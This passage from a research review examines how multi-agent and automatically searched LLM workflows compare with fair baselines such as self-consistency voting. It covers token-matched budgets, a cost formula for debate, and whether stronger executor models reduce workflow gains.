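Self-consistency varies less, but it still varies. The AFlow and ScoreFlow papers both ran it with GPT-4o-mini on the same six question sets.

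| Question set | Voting score in the AFlow paper | Voting score in the ScoreFlow paper |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 88.6 |
| MATH | 50.4 | 53.8 |
| HumanEval | 91.6 | 92.9 |
| MBPP | 73.6 | 71.3 |
| DROP | 78.8 | 83.2 |
| HotpotQA | 68.9 | 74.0 |

ScoreFlow solved 94.6% of GSM8K problems, six points more than voting did in the ScoreFlow paper but only two points more than voting did in the AFlow paper. Results on MATH are also hard to compare across papers. In the FlowSteer experiments, one plain call to GPT-4o-mini solved 60.9% of 128 MATH problems, while AFlow's best workflow, with the same model as executor, solved 56.2% of MATH in the AFlow paper. The FlowSteer problems were probably easier, so combining the two tables would make AFlow look worse than using no workflow.

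Other differences also make the results hard to compare. FlowReasoner's main table compares methods that ran on different executors. W4S's workflow for MMLU-Pro usually generates 30 responses per question, while self-consistency usually gets five. Scores on several benchmarks, such as GSM8K, are already close to the maximum, and a two-point lead there may depend on how a program extracts the final number.

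Rerunning published systems in a shared setup helps only if the baselines are also set up carefully. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) compares fifteen published systems on the same executor and data splits. In its tests, voting over five answers solved 19.8% of MATH, while a plain call solved 36.7%. Step-by-step prompting alone scored 16.4%, so the prompt was probably at fault, perhaps because of the answer format. If so, the 19.8% doesn't show how well voting works with a sound prompt.

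The pooled evidence still leans against multi-agent systems. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected 474 comparisons from nine studies, each between a multi-agent system, usually hand-made, and a baseline with several samples or a matched budget. The multi-agent system scored 4.2 points lower on average. Of 123 configurations that beat a single call, 53 lost their lead once the baseline could sample repeatedly. The studies are not a random selection, and six were designed as sceptical audits. One method led by 8.9 points in its inventors' paper but trailed by 2.4 in a later audit.

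### What a fair test would hold equal

Five things need to match.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Executor | The same model, version and reasoning setting for every method |
| Tokens per question | Enough samples for the baseline to use as many tokens as the workflow |
| Tools | The same interpreter, tests and search engine for both sides |
| Tuning data | The same validation questions, also used to tune the baseline's prompt, answer format and number of samples |
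| Seeds | Several complete searches or training runs, as well as several runs of the final workflow |

Matching tokens takes more than counting agents. Suppose $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and from the second round each agent also reads the others' latest messages. If $r$ is the share of a single sample's tokens that the model writes (the rest being the prompt), Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the debate costs as much as

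$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

independent samples. With five agents and three rounds this is $15 + 40r$. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions, it came to about 22 samples, so the customary five-answer vote would have had less than a quarter of the debate's tokens. A vote among 16 answers solved 58.1% with about 14,000 tokens per question. The debate solved 56.7% with about 19,600. The test was too small to separate the two scores, but it rules out a large advantage for debate with this model.

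Token budgets don't always have to be equal for a comparison to be useful. A workflow that beats a baseline using at least as many tokens has a real lead over that baseline. If a baseline does as well with no more tokens, the workflow has added nothing. When a workflow wins with a larger budget, as in many published results, it is unclear whether its design or the extra tokens produced the gain.

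Researchers also have to decide which tokens to count. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) found that their single agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote, because every call rereads the conversation. Matching total tokens would mostly have penalised the multi-agent system for repeated prompts, so they capped the tokens written instead.

The condition on tuning data also applies when searched workflows lose. *MetaAgent-X* reports 24.1% for AFlow and 20.4% for Meta Agent Search on Qwen3-8B, both below a plain call. But it reused AFlow's released workflows and Meta Agent Search's released mathematics agent, which earlier searches had found with other executors. A fair comparison would have repeated the searches with Qwen3-8B.

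### Whether stronger models shrink the gain

If better models make fewer mistakes, workflows have fewer to fix. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (journal title *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*). They compared 260 configurations of single and multi-agent systems, holding tools, prompts and compute equal, and estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of a task. Results also depended heavily on the kind of task. They ranged from 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits into parts, to 70% worse on step-by-step planning.

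The 45% figure is a rough guide at best. Yang and Shi point out that the statistical effect behind it is no longer significant under a stricter correction. They also tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with six models. Their hand-built team of three agents did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. The team did worse partly because of its design, since the planning agent never saw the tool descriptions.

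The results of Jwalapuram and colleagues fit the rule only loosely. With GPT-5, automatic methods beat voting on HLE-Maths, where one call solved 30% of problems. They lost to voting on SWE-Bench Lite, where one call solved 44%, and on the two sets where one call solved over 80%. GPT-4o solved under 5% of HLE-Maths and gained nothing from workflows there. A workflow may need an executor that can do most of the steps but often fails to combine them.

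In earlier results from the workflow literature, workflows gain fewer points over a plain call when the executor is stronger, but they remove a fairly steady share of the plain call's errors. The last column below gives this share, which is the gain divided by the plain call's error rate.

| System and executor | Plain call | With workflow | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
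| FlowSteer, Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 60.6 | 76.8 | 16.2 | 41% |
| FlowSteer, Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 77.5 | 86.9 | 9.4 | 42% |
| FlowSteer, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 78.4 | 87.2 | 8.8 | 41% |
| FlowMAS, Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 56.5 | 70.5 | 14.0 | 32% |
| FlowMAS, GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 71.5 | 81.4 | 9.9 | 35% |
| FlowMAS, Gemma 4 26B (2026) | 79.1 | 86.9 | 7.8 | 37% |

FlowBot shows the opposite pattern, removing a larger share of the smaller model's errors. On questions that require searching Wikipedia, it removed 45% of the errors of a small Qwen3.5 model and 18% of those of a model about a hundred times larger. All three systems used a single plain call to the model as the baseline here, so voting over several samples might have removed some of the same errors.

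Upgrading the model usually improves accuracy more than any workflow does. On GPQA-Diamond, AFlow with GPT-4o scored 52.0% and cost $131, including the search. One call per question to GPT-5 scored 87.1% and cost $7.

None of these studies compares a frontier model that writes its own orchestration code or directs sub-agents, an arrangement that has become common in 2026, with the same model sampled repeatedly using an equal number of tokens. Anthropic's documentation of Claude Code's dynamic workflows doesn't include such a comparison either. In the closest experiment, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, a model that rewrote its own program beat the same model retrying on an equal budget on the ARC-AGI-3 games. A direct test would be expensive to run. It would give one session of the model a token allowance and the freedom to delegate, split the same allowance among independent sessions with a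 final call to choose the best result, and compare the two on the same tasks.
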